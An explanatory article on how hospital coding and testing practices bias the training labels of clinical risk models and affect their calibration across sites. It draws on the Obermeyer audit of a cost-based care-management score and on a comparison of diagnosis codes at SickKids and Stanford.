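# Hospital bias in training labels, and the calibration of clinical risk models across hospitals

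## How a hospital record becomes a label, and what calibration measures

A clinical risk model is an equation or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood results and past diagnoses, and estimates the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Doctors use these models to help decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. Older models are mostly regression equations and newer ones often use machine learning, but both learn from the recorded outcomes of past patients. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is its label, which may be a diagnosis code, a death, a readmission or a length of stay. A label may also be a proxy, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of the one of interest, as when the cost of a patient's care is used to represent how ill the patient is.

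Hospitals keep the records behind these labels to treat patients, report on quality and collect payment. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide to building models from such records, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn that a hospital database does not exactly match the patient's true state. Some of the mismatch is random, and some is systematic because each hospital tests, codes and documents in its own way. The systematic part is label bias. A model trained on one hospital's labels can learn that hospital's practices along with the diseases, and may then give wrong probabilities elsewhere. The usual check is external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it.

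### From illness to label

Suppose a 62-year-old woman wakes short of breath because she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. A researcher who wants to train a model to detect these clots needs a table that marks each patient who had one with a 1 and everyone else with a 0. Many things have to go right for this woman to be marked with a 1.

People with a clot enter the data only if they reach a hospital, and local referral patterns influence which hospital they reach. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the size of this effect with a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, against 10% at the other centres. This is a real difference in illness, but in a dataset it looks just like a difference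 in record-keeping.

Next, a doctor has to suspect a clot and order a scan. Many doctors use the Wells score, a checklist that estimates the chance of embolism before any scan. One of its items is whether another diagnosis is less likely than embolism. Doctors agree only moderately on that item, with a kappa of 0.50 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). So one doctor may scan the woman while another sends her home with antibiotics for a chest infection. If she is sent home, her label is 0, the same as a healthy patient's. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when they know outcomes only for the patients whom someone chose to test or treat.

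A hospital's testing habits affect what its records contain. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, and found about five times as many for the severely ill as for the healthy. According to *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a review of how researchers reuse laboratory data, first-line care produces mostly normal values on a short list of tests, while specialists at academic hospitals order more unusual tests and get more abnormal results. Hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning to have results ready for the ward round, so a sample taken at another hour often means that somebody was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour of a test order predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does.

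Then someone has to read the scan and make the diagnosis. Van Calster and colleagues cite an exercise in which seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. A model had marked half of the images as pneumonia, so the set was probably harder than a normal day's work. They also cite a review of 27 studies of delirium, the sudden confusion common in hospital patients. Staff had used about ten different methods to look for it, some once and some several times a day, and the share of patients found to have it varied widely.

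Coding comes after that. Hospitals translate diagnoses into the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalogue of well over 100,000 codes, and who does the translating depends on the country:

- In the United States a certified coder reads the chart once the stay is over. Software then turns the codes into a payment group, on which Medicare, the public insurer for older people, has based hospital payments since 1983. Codes for serious additional illnesses can justify a higher payment tier, as *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* explains, so a hospital has a financial reason to look for them.
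- In most Canadian emergency departments the doctor writes down a diagnosis, sometimes a provisional one, and a coder later converts it. *Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data* points to the room for error in that second step.
- In the Australian state of Tasmania any clinician in the emergency department can enter the code, including one who never treated the patient.

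Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, had two reviewers read 300 charts from the four public emergency departments in Tasmania. The reviewers agreed exactly on the quality of the code in 208 charts. Among those, 66.8% of the codes were accurate and 73.6% were usable for research or planning. The usable share ranged from 63.6% at one hospital to 88.9% at another, but the best hospital contributed only 27 charts. A chi-square test on the published counts shows that a spread that wide would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the hospitals did not differ. The overall percentages are more reliable than the ranking of hospitals, though they may be too high because they leave out every chart on which the reviewers disagreed.

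Codes have other weaknesses as labels. Albu and colleagues note that they usually don't record when the diagnosis was made, that hospitals both undercode and overcode, and that a code can refer to a disease that doctors considered and then ruled out.

The last step is extraction, in which an engineer copies the data out of the hospital's systems and a researcher turns the copy into a table. A query can miss patients because someone mistyped an item's name or because one ward uses its own form. If the researcher builds the label from an official definition instead of a code, two people working from the same document can write programs that produce different labels. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* describes six sites that shared a common data format but used six different sets of codes for the same injectable antibiotic,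 vancomycin. The model could recognise only the training site's codes. Vancomycin was an input to that model, but a label built from drug orders would fail in the same way.

A 0 beside the woman's name could mean that no one scanned her, that a radiologist missed the clot, that a clinician entered the code for chest pain instead, or that a query skipped her ward. A hospital's label sensitivity is the share of true cases that its records mark as cases. It can differ between two hospitals whose patients are equally ill.

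### Why models fail to transport

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that modellers should expect performance to drop at a new site, and they count the same hospital at a later date as a new site. The problem dates back to the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961 and which failed on patients from elsewhere. Twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic engine on one site's data that would work at others, because surveys showed that how often diseases occur and how they present vary so much from place to place.

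Lasko and colleagues trace every such failure to a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and they divide the sources of difference into two groups. The modeller controls the first, the "experimental" sources. A model may overfit, meaning that it relies on patterns that occur in the training data by chance. Information that would not be available in use may leak into training, as when patient numbers happen to run in order from mostly sick to mostly healthy. Hospitals may also define variables differently, for example by filing equivalent blood tests under different codes or counting different things as the outcome.

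A model may estimate something other than what a decision requires. A 1997 model of death from pneumonia estimated how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, but its builders hoped to use it to choose patients who could safely go home. Patients with asthma did well in the data because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care, so a rule that sent them home because of those results would have been dangerous.

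The other group is "inherent" in how sites generate data. Lasko and colleagues explain it with a causal diagram. In outline, the causes of disease, such as genes, diet and exposure to drugs, vary from place to place. They produce the disease, which produces effects. In a heart attack, the disease is the sudden death of heart muscle, and the effects include chest pain and shortness of breath. Hospital staff can rarely record any of this directly, so they record observations such as test results, images, drug lists, billing codes and notes. The site shapes these observations through its instruments, staff, routines and financial incentives. It also influences which observations staff make and when, as do the illness and earlier observations. A model that predicts from observations can therefore learn patterns specific to the site along with those of the illness. Given enough data, it can detect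 that an X-ray came from a particular machine or that a blood test took place on a weekend.

In the diagram, a model given the true causes and effects of disease would be free of the site's influence, but only if the label depends on the disease alone. A diagnosis code also depends on the site, and Lasko and colleagues list billing codes among the observations. When the code is the label, the site affects the labels as well as the inputs, so even complete knowledge of the patient's body would not remove the site's influence.

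Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much each source contributes, though they suspect that the inherent sources cause many of the failures. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* gives this a little support. Its models generally did worse at other hospitals than at their own, and reweighting the data to correct for differences in patients' characteristics helped little. Something besides the mix of patients contributed to the drop, but the result does not identify it.

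As a remedy, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in the preprint of the same paper, propose splitting a model into a "process model", which each site would train to infer the hidden causes and effects from its own records, and a "disease model", which all sites would share. Their nearest precedent is a system for retinal scans that had an error rate of 5.5% on its original scanner and 46% on a different make. When its developers retrained only the part that converts an image into a map of tissue layers, the error rate on the new scanner fell to 3%. The developers could do this because they knew which hidden variable they wanted and could label it by hand, but few conditions in a hospital record have a hidden variable that is so visible.

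### Discrimination and calibration

The two properties of a model that matter most when it moves to another hospital are discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

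The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but would put a woman who almost certainly has cancer below any sensible cut-off for major surgery. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe the AUROC as a measure of an ideally calibrated version of the model, whatever probabilities the real model returns.

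Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, explain it with rain. If it stays dry after an 80% forecast, the forecast was not wrong. Over a long run of days with that forecast, though, it should rain on about 80% of them. To measure calibration, statisticians fit a small logistic regression to the patients at the new site:

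logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the model's prediction for a patient, Y is the recorded label, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Perfect predictions would give a = 0 and b = 1.

The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, so the regression can only shift all predictions up or down together. An intercept above 0 means that predictions are too low on average, and one below 0 means that they are too high. The calibration slope is the value of b from a separate fit that estimates both a and b. The a from that fit is not the calibration intercept. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with risks too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means that predictions are not extreme enough.

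Among 894 women who were not in its development data, ADNEX, for example, had an AUROC of 0.91, a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81. The ranking was excellent and the spread about right, but an intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 20%. A poor slope distorts high and low predictions. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.63, a prediction of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 80%, and a prediction of 10% to about 20%.

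*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports that slope for a real model of coronary artery disease, developed on data from 18 European and American centres and then applied in Innsbruck. The intercept there was −1.04, so the model overestimated risk, even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the development data (31%). The direction of the error is therefore hard to guess from prevalence alone.

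A model whose predictions are accurate on average can still have a poor calibration slope. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found a nearly perfect intercept of 0.019 but a slope of 0.72. The model was accurate for predicted risks up to about 15% but overestimated risk above 20%, where the sickest patients are. For this reason statisticians also ask for a calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk over the whole range.

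If a and b are off, a hospital can put its own values into the formula and use the corrected probabilities. This is the simplest form of recalibration, which adjusts a model's risks to local data without rebuilding the model. It doesn't change the ranking of patients, so the AUROC stays the same. But because Y in the formula is the local label, the intercept and slope measure how well the model's risks agree with the hospital's records. They measure agreement with actual illness only to the extent that the records reflect it.

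### From probability to decision

Calibration matters because doctors act on probabilities. Let C_FP be the harm of treating someone who does not need it (a false positive) and C_FN the harm of missing someone who does (a false negative). For a patient with risk p, treating costs (1 − p) · C_FP on average and not treating costs p · C_FN. Treatment is the better choice when p is above the point where the two are equal:

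threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Flores and colleagues credit Pauker and Kassirer with an early version of this reasoning in medicine. How to weigh the two errors is a matter of judgment, and for ADNEX, clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%.

The formula only works with a true probability. If the probability is inflated, people who should not be treated will be selected for treatment, however well the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. The NICE Framingham model ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual 20%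 threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

A hospital can move the threshold of a miscalibrated model, and Flores and colleagues point out that a model needs to be right only about which side of the threshold each group of patients falls on. But finding the new threshold takes local outcome data, and Silva Filho and colleagues note that the hospital must repeat the search each time the costs or the share of ill patients changes. With calibrated probabilities, the formula gives the threshold directly.

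The share of ill patients also matters for alerts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom a model flags, specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true cases. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94 at each of two hospitals with 10,000 patients.

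| | Hospital where 2% have the condition | Hospital where 7% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 700 |
| True alerts | 120 | 420 |
| False alarms | 588 | 558 |
| PPV | 17% | 43% |

With the same model and the same error rates, nearly half of the alerts nurses receive would be real at one hospital, but only one in six at the other.

Calibration also shifts between the hospitals. Suppose the model was calibrated at the 7% hospital, and patients with the condition look the same at both hospitals, as do patients without it. Flores and colleagues then correct each prediction by multiplying its odds by the second hospital's odds of disease divided by the first's, here about 0.27. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a real risk of about 6% at the second hospital, well under the threshold in the cancer example. But if 7% of patients are ill at both hospitals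 and the second records only two in every seven of them, the correction would still make the predictions match that hospital's records, and they would be far below the patients' actual risk.

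## A care-management score trained on the cost of care

Care-management programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems and insurers in the United States use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover roughly 200 million people a year. They are meant to rank patients by how much care they will need, but no database records future need. Developers commonly train on next year's cost as a proxy label because insurance claims record spending.

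### One score at one hospital

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the largest of these scores. Unlike most outside researchers, they knew the algorithm's inputs and training objective, and could link its predictions to what later happened to the patients.

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered its primary-care patients in risk-based insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. For each patient and year, the algorithm used the previous year's claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. It predicted total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked the primary-care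 doctor to consider enrolment.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The gap in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier studies had associated with a 30% difference in mortality.

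The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. Starting at the 97th percentile, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance, so 46.5% shows how large the gap was and does not predict what a better model would achieve. Comparing the Black share of those identified (17.7%) with the Black share of the sample (about 12%) would have missed the problem. Finding it required comparing how ill the two groups were.

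### Calibrated for cost, miscalibrated for health

The score was well calibrated to cost, its training label, for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, costs were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking calibration against cost separately for each group would have found almost nothing to correct.

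The bias arises because equally sick patients can have different costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs averaged $1,801 less per year than White patients' costs. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other causes, such as transport, time off work, and patients' trust in doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

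A score can be calibrated for cost in two groups but miscalibrated for illness in both, as an invented example shows. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of care a year for a White patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five then both cost $20,000, and a perfect model of cost gives them the same score. If a hospital uses that score to estimate illness, and the groups are of equal size, the best single estimate is 4.5 conditions. That is half a condition too few for the Black patient and half too many for the White patient, although the average error is zero.

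If R is the score, C is cost and H is health, then E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]. A more accurate model of cost would not close this gap, because the gap comes from cost itself. The simple recalibration formula would not close it either, because it keeps patients in the same order.

The arithmetic does not depend on race. *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), written testimony to the US Senate's finance committee, extends the argument to poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and to any population that gets less care than it needs. That would include the patients of a hospital that gives equally ill people less care than other hospitals do, and a cost label would make them look healthier than they are. The 2019 audit did not compare hospitals, so this remains an inference.

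Real models can also have errors of this sort when their average prediction is accurate. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and re-audited the synthetic copy of the data that Obermeyer's team had released. Over all patients, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions, against 1.36 observed. The researchers then sorted patients into groups with similar predictors of illness. In a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the data, the prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier groups, it was too high by 0.19 to 0.72. For the sickest 3%, the prediction was 4.3 conditions, but they had 7.7.

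The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. They were more often in the high-blood-pressure group (49% of Black patient-years against 33% of White), where the score was too low for everybody, and within that group it was too low for them by a further 0.61 conditions. Better calibration across the range of illness would address the first problem but not the second.

### Changing the label

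If the label is the cause, training on another label should help. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by building three models in the same way from the same inputs, again without race. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

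| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues read these results as showing that the models perform similarly, apart from the racial make-up of the group. That is a little generous, since a buyer who cares about total cost would lose more than a quarter of the spending captured by the cost model if they switched to the chronic-conditions model. Avoidable costs are a better argument for switching. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that end in an emergency department, and the chronic-conditions model captures almost as much of those costs as the cost model (18.2% against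 18.7%) while nearly doubling the share of Black patients.

Cost can be defended as a label because these programmes are partly meant to reduce spending. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. People who favour cost and people who favour a count of conditions both assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Neither label can be used to test that assumption, because it concerns the programme's causal effect on patients.

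Doctors were involved in most enrolment decisions, but they corrected the score only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the same enrolment rate in each band of the score and chosen patients at random within it, the figure would have been 18.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

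After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer. Wyden (2024), a senator who then chaired the finance committee, identifies it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

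The original audit covered one hospital, but the replication shows that the pattern was national, at least for people with commercial insurance. The replication gives only a single total, with no breakdown by hospital. It also tested a prototype, and there is little record of what happened next. Obermeyer testified in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that developers often present predictors of cost as predictors of "health risk". According to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*, he also testified that it was unclear whether this particular algorithm was still on the market.

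The re-audit by Modenesi and colleagues supports the view that the choice of label caused the bias. They trained two models of the same type on the same inputs, a cost model to predict cost and a health model to predict the number of conditions. The Black–White gap in prediction error was 0.13 conditions for the health model, 0.47 smaller than for the cost model. The cost model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, a bias that a check on race alone would miss. The health model showed no such difference between women and men. These figures come from synthetic data that only approximate the original patient data.

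### When leaving a feature out helps

Often a developer has only the proxy label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding a feature that helps predict a biased label can make the model worse at predicting the true outcome. The usual advice to give a model every available feature, on the grounds that useful features help and useless ones do no harm, can therefore fail when the label is biased.

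Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that the developer might add. Both models predict Y′, one from X alone and one from X and Z, and both face judgment by their mean squared error against Y. The theorem is:

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2K

G = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]

K = E[Cov(prediction from X and Z, Y | X)]

G is the improvement in predicting the proxy, and it is never negative. K is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the truth, among people who are alike in X. Any improvement on the proxy therefore makes predictions of the truth worse, unless the larger model's predictions also move with the truth. A corollary covers a single feature Z that enters the model linearly. The developer should leave Z out if, among people alike in X, it has opposite correlations with the proxy and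 the truth, or no correlation with the truth. The problem arises only when the label has systematic error. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, more information helps as usual.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the intuition with arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up that record there. Other things being equal, that person will also offend less in future. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again, so a model trained on future arrests that knows the neighbourhood will rate the less dangerous person as the higher risk.

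For a test in medicine, the researchers returned to the synthetic care-management data and trained two models to predict future cost. The larger used 150 predictors covering demographics, current health and past spending. The smaller used only the 128 that describe current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Its training required no health label, so it is a useful option for a developer who has only cost data. Because the researchers dropped the other 22 predictors together, the test does not separate the effect of past spending from that of age, sex or race.

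### Hospital as a feature

A model trained on several hospitals' records could take the hospital as an input, and the theorem shows when this is a mistake. Suppose two hospitals of equal size have patients who look alike in X. Hospital A records a disease in 4% of its patients, and hospital B records it in 8%. A model that ignores the hospital predicts 6% for everyone, while a model that includes it predicts 4% at A and 8% at B, which fits the records better. The table compares both models' predictions with the patients' true risks, in squared percentage points.

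| True risk at A and at B | Error without the hospital | Error with the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 16 | 20 |
| 9% and 11% | 17 | 17 |
| 8% and 12% | 20 | 16 |

If patients are equally ill and B is better at recording the disease, the hospital feature makes predictions worse. If B's patients are sicker by as much as the records suggest, it improves them. The feature helps only when the true difference is more than half the recorded one, and for a linear model the theorem implies this in general. The developer sees identical records in all three rows, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest getting the true label for a small subset of people, which may be enough to compare sets of features even when it is too small to train on.

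The neighbourhood argument also applies here. If two patients have the same number of recorded diagnoses, the one from the hospital that records less is probably sicker. But a model trained to predict next year's recorded diagnoses will give that patient a lower risk score if the hospital is one of its inputs.

When the errors are in the inputs, the opposite choice can be better. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a risk model that used family history of disease, which was under-reported more for Black participants. The model underestimated their risk when race was not an input. Adding race improved calibration and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Similarly, including a patient's hospital as an input could help if the hospital keeps poor patient histories and hurt if it misses diagnoses used as labels,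 and many hospitals will do both.

Deleting the hospital's name may not be enough either, because other inputs can identify the hospital. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) demonstrates the equivalent problem with gender in 1,112 applications to a master's programme. The researchers added an artificial advantage for men to the admission scores, then trained models on numerical summaries of the application text, leaving out the gender field. The summaries still identified gender with an AUROC of 0.996, and by the researchers' formula a model would inherit about nine-tenths of the added advantage. They then wrote several hundred criteria clearly relevant to an applicant's quality, had a language model score each application on them, and trained on those scores alone. This narrowed the gap between groups and improved the quality of the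 admitted class. A hospital model could similarly use only inputs with a medical reason to predict the disease. The selection would probably have to be strict, since Lasko and colleagues warn that a model can recognise an X-ray machine, and the admissions experiment cannot show whether this approach would work on patient records.

### Testing a label before using it

Obermeyer and colleagues compared labels by training a full model on each one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers a less demanding check called AEquity. Its premise is that if a label means the same thing in two groups, the labelled patients should be about equally hard for a neural network to learn in both.

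The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers train it on each group separately with increasing numbers of patients and plot its error against the sample size. They use the shape of that curve to estimate how many patients the network needs, and report the base-2 logarithm of that number. When several labels are available, they recommend the one with the smallest difference between groups.

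The test used 1,024 patients from the care-management data, about 3% of those available, half of them Black and half White. Among high-risk patients, the difference between the groups was 0.47 when the label was total cost (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scale is logarithmic, so one group needed a sample about 40% larger than the other. When the label was chronic conditions, there was no clear difference (the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with every label, though it was smallest for chronic conditions.

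The method therefore picked the same label that the 2019 audit had favoured, using a small sample. But it measures how similar two groups look under a label, not whether the label is right, so a label that missed the same kinds of illness in both groups would pass.

That weakness shows in the researchers' second use of it to choose a label, on 47,261 participants in a US national health survey. The difference between Black and White participants was smaller for deaths within five years (0.60) than for deaths within one year (1.00). Training on five-year deaths, with extra data from Black participants, cut the gap in AUROC between the groups by up to 80%. But a model that predicts five-year deaths is of little use to a clinic that needs to know who may die this year, even if it performs more equally across the groups.

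*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than an unwanted one. The test calibrates the score separately to each outcome and compares the prediction errors. The score passes only if its error is reliably lower for the intended outcome. On admissions data, a model passed with gender as the unwanted outcome but not with race. A hospital could use high cost as the unwanted outcome, but it would still need a measure of health as the intended one.

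### Where the health label comes from

Any such measure also comes from the hospital's records. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit against a recorded outcome can't detect bias in the outcome itself, and that theirs worked only because a better outcome was available. That outcome, the count of active chronic conditions, includes a condition only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses and records it. In the 2019 sample, Black patients had more active conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 against 4.94). If having fewer visits left some of Black patients' illnesses undiagnosed, the count understates the gap, and a model trained on it will still underestimate their needs, though by less than a model trained on cost.

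Blood pressure and laboratory values are harder for a coder to distort, and in the audit they agreed with the count. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) builds on this kind of evidence, using measurements that the bias does not affect to correct a biased outcome. One test dataset, which is partly simulated, pairs emergency-department spending with blood pressure, cholesterol, HbA1c and a depression score. In routine care, though, a hospital has an HbA1c result only for patients whose doctor ordered the test.

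The audit covered a single academic hospital, so it also can't show whether the health label would remove bias between hospitals. Broadly the same doctors and coders produced both groups' records. The count of conditions can differ between two hospitals because one diagnoses and codes more thoroughly, and a model trained on that count would then rank equally ill patients differently depending on where they went for care.

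## The same illness recorded differently at two hospitals

If one hospital records a disease more often than another, its patients may be sicker, or it may only diagnose and code more thoroughly. For some conditions, a blood test helps tell these apart because it shows whether a patient has the condition regardless of the code the hospital assigns.

### Seven conditions, each labelled twice

Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, used blood tests to compare the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) with Stanford's children's hospital in California. They included 59,298 inpatient admissions at SickKids and 24,639 at Stanford, all of children aged 28 days to 17 years, between June 2018 and August 2022. They left out younger babies because only Stanford's hospital has a maternity unit and so admits healthy newborns. The children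 at the two hospitals were similar in age and sex, with a median age of six at both. Deaths were rare at both (0.5% and 0.8% of admissions).

The researchers chose seven conditions that a laboratory result can define. They labelled every admission both by test result, at several levels of severity, and by whether the hospital had assigned a relevant diagnosis code. The table shows the share of admissions with each label. The test columns count admissions with at least a mild abnormality, using the same threshold at both hospitals. The odds ratios compare Stanford with SickKids, adjusted for age group and repeat admissions of the same child.

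| Condition | Test, SickKids | Test, Stanford | Odds ratio | Code, SickKids | Code, Stanford | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.6% | 14.0% | 1.8 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 15.1 |
| High potassium | 5.7% | 7.5% | 1.3 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 18.4 |
| Low blood sugar | 6.5% | 8.9% | 1.5 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
| Low sodium | 10.4% | 22.9% | 2.6 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.2 |
| Low neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) | 8.2% | 7.8% | 0.9 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
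| Anaemia | 35.8% | 46.4% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9.7 |
| Low platelets | 11.9% | 15.6% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 8.7% | 14.8 |

Test results also differed between the hospitals, but less than the codes did. Low sodium was clearly more common at Stanford, which accounts for a good part of the coding gap for that condition. Differences in test results can't account for the rest of the table. The hospitals found low neutrophils about equally often, yet the odds of a code at Stanford were 2.2 times higher. For kidney injury, high potassium and low platelets, the odds ratio for codes was 8 to 14 times the odds ratio for tests.

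Mild abnormalities may not need a code, but for some conditions SickKids also left most severe ones uncoded. It had 810 admissions with severely high potassium and only 38 with a code for high potassium at any level, so at most 5% of the severe cases were coded. Stanford had 588 severe cases and 353 coded admissions, so at most 60% were coded. Some of these omissions may be correct. A damaged blood sample can give a falsely high potassium reading, and a doctor who repeats the test and gets a normal result has nothing to code.

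Compared with the laboratory labels, the codes had a mean specificity of 0.98 but a mean sensitivity of 0.20, so on average they missed four in five children with a condition. Sensitivity was lower at SickKids than at Stanford at every level of severity.

The codes also followed illness less closely across wards at SickKids than at Stanford. At Stanford, wards where tests found more of a condition also tended to have more codes for it, with rank correlations from 0.51 to 0.87 (1 would mean the wards ranked in the same order on both measures). At SickKids, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.36. A model trained on SickKids codes could therefore learn more about which wards write codes than about which wards have ill children.

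### The laboratory label has local habits too

SickKids ordered fewer tests per day than Stanford for all seven conditions. An admission without a test counts as normal in the table, so some of Stanford's higher rates may come from testing more often.

The hospitals also used different reference ranges for normal results, and SickKids based some of its ranges on a Canadian project that measured healthy children. Low platelets were more common at SickKids under each hospital's own range (18.0% of admissions against 15.6%), but more common at Stanford under the common threshold (15.6% against 11.9%). The order also reversed for high potassium. A developer who labels patients by the laboratory system's "abnormal" flag would therefore get different results from one who applies a common threshold to the measured values, even for the same children.

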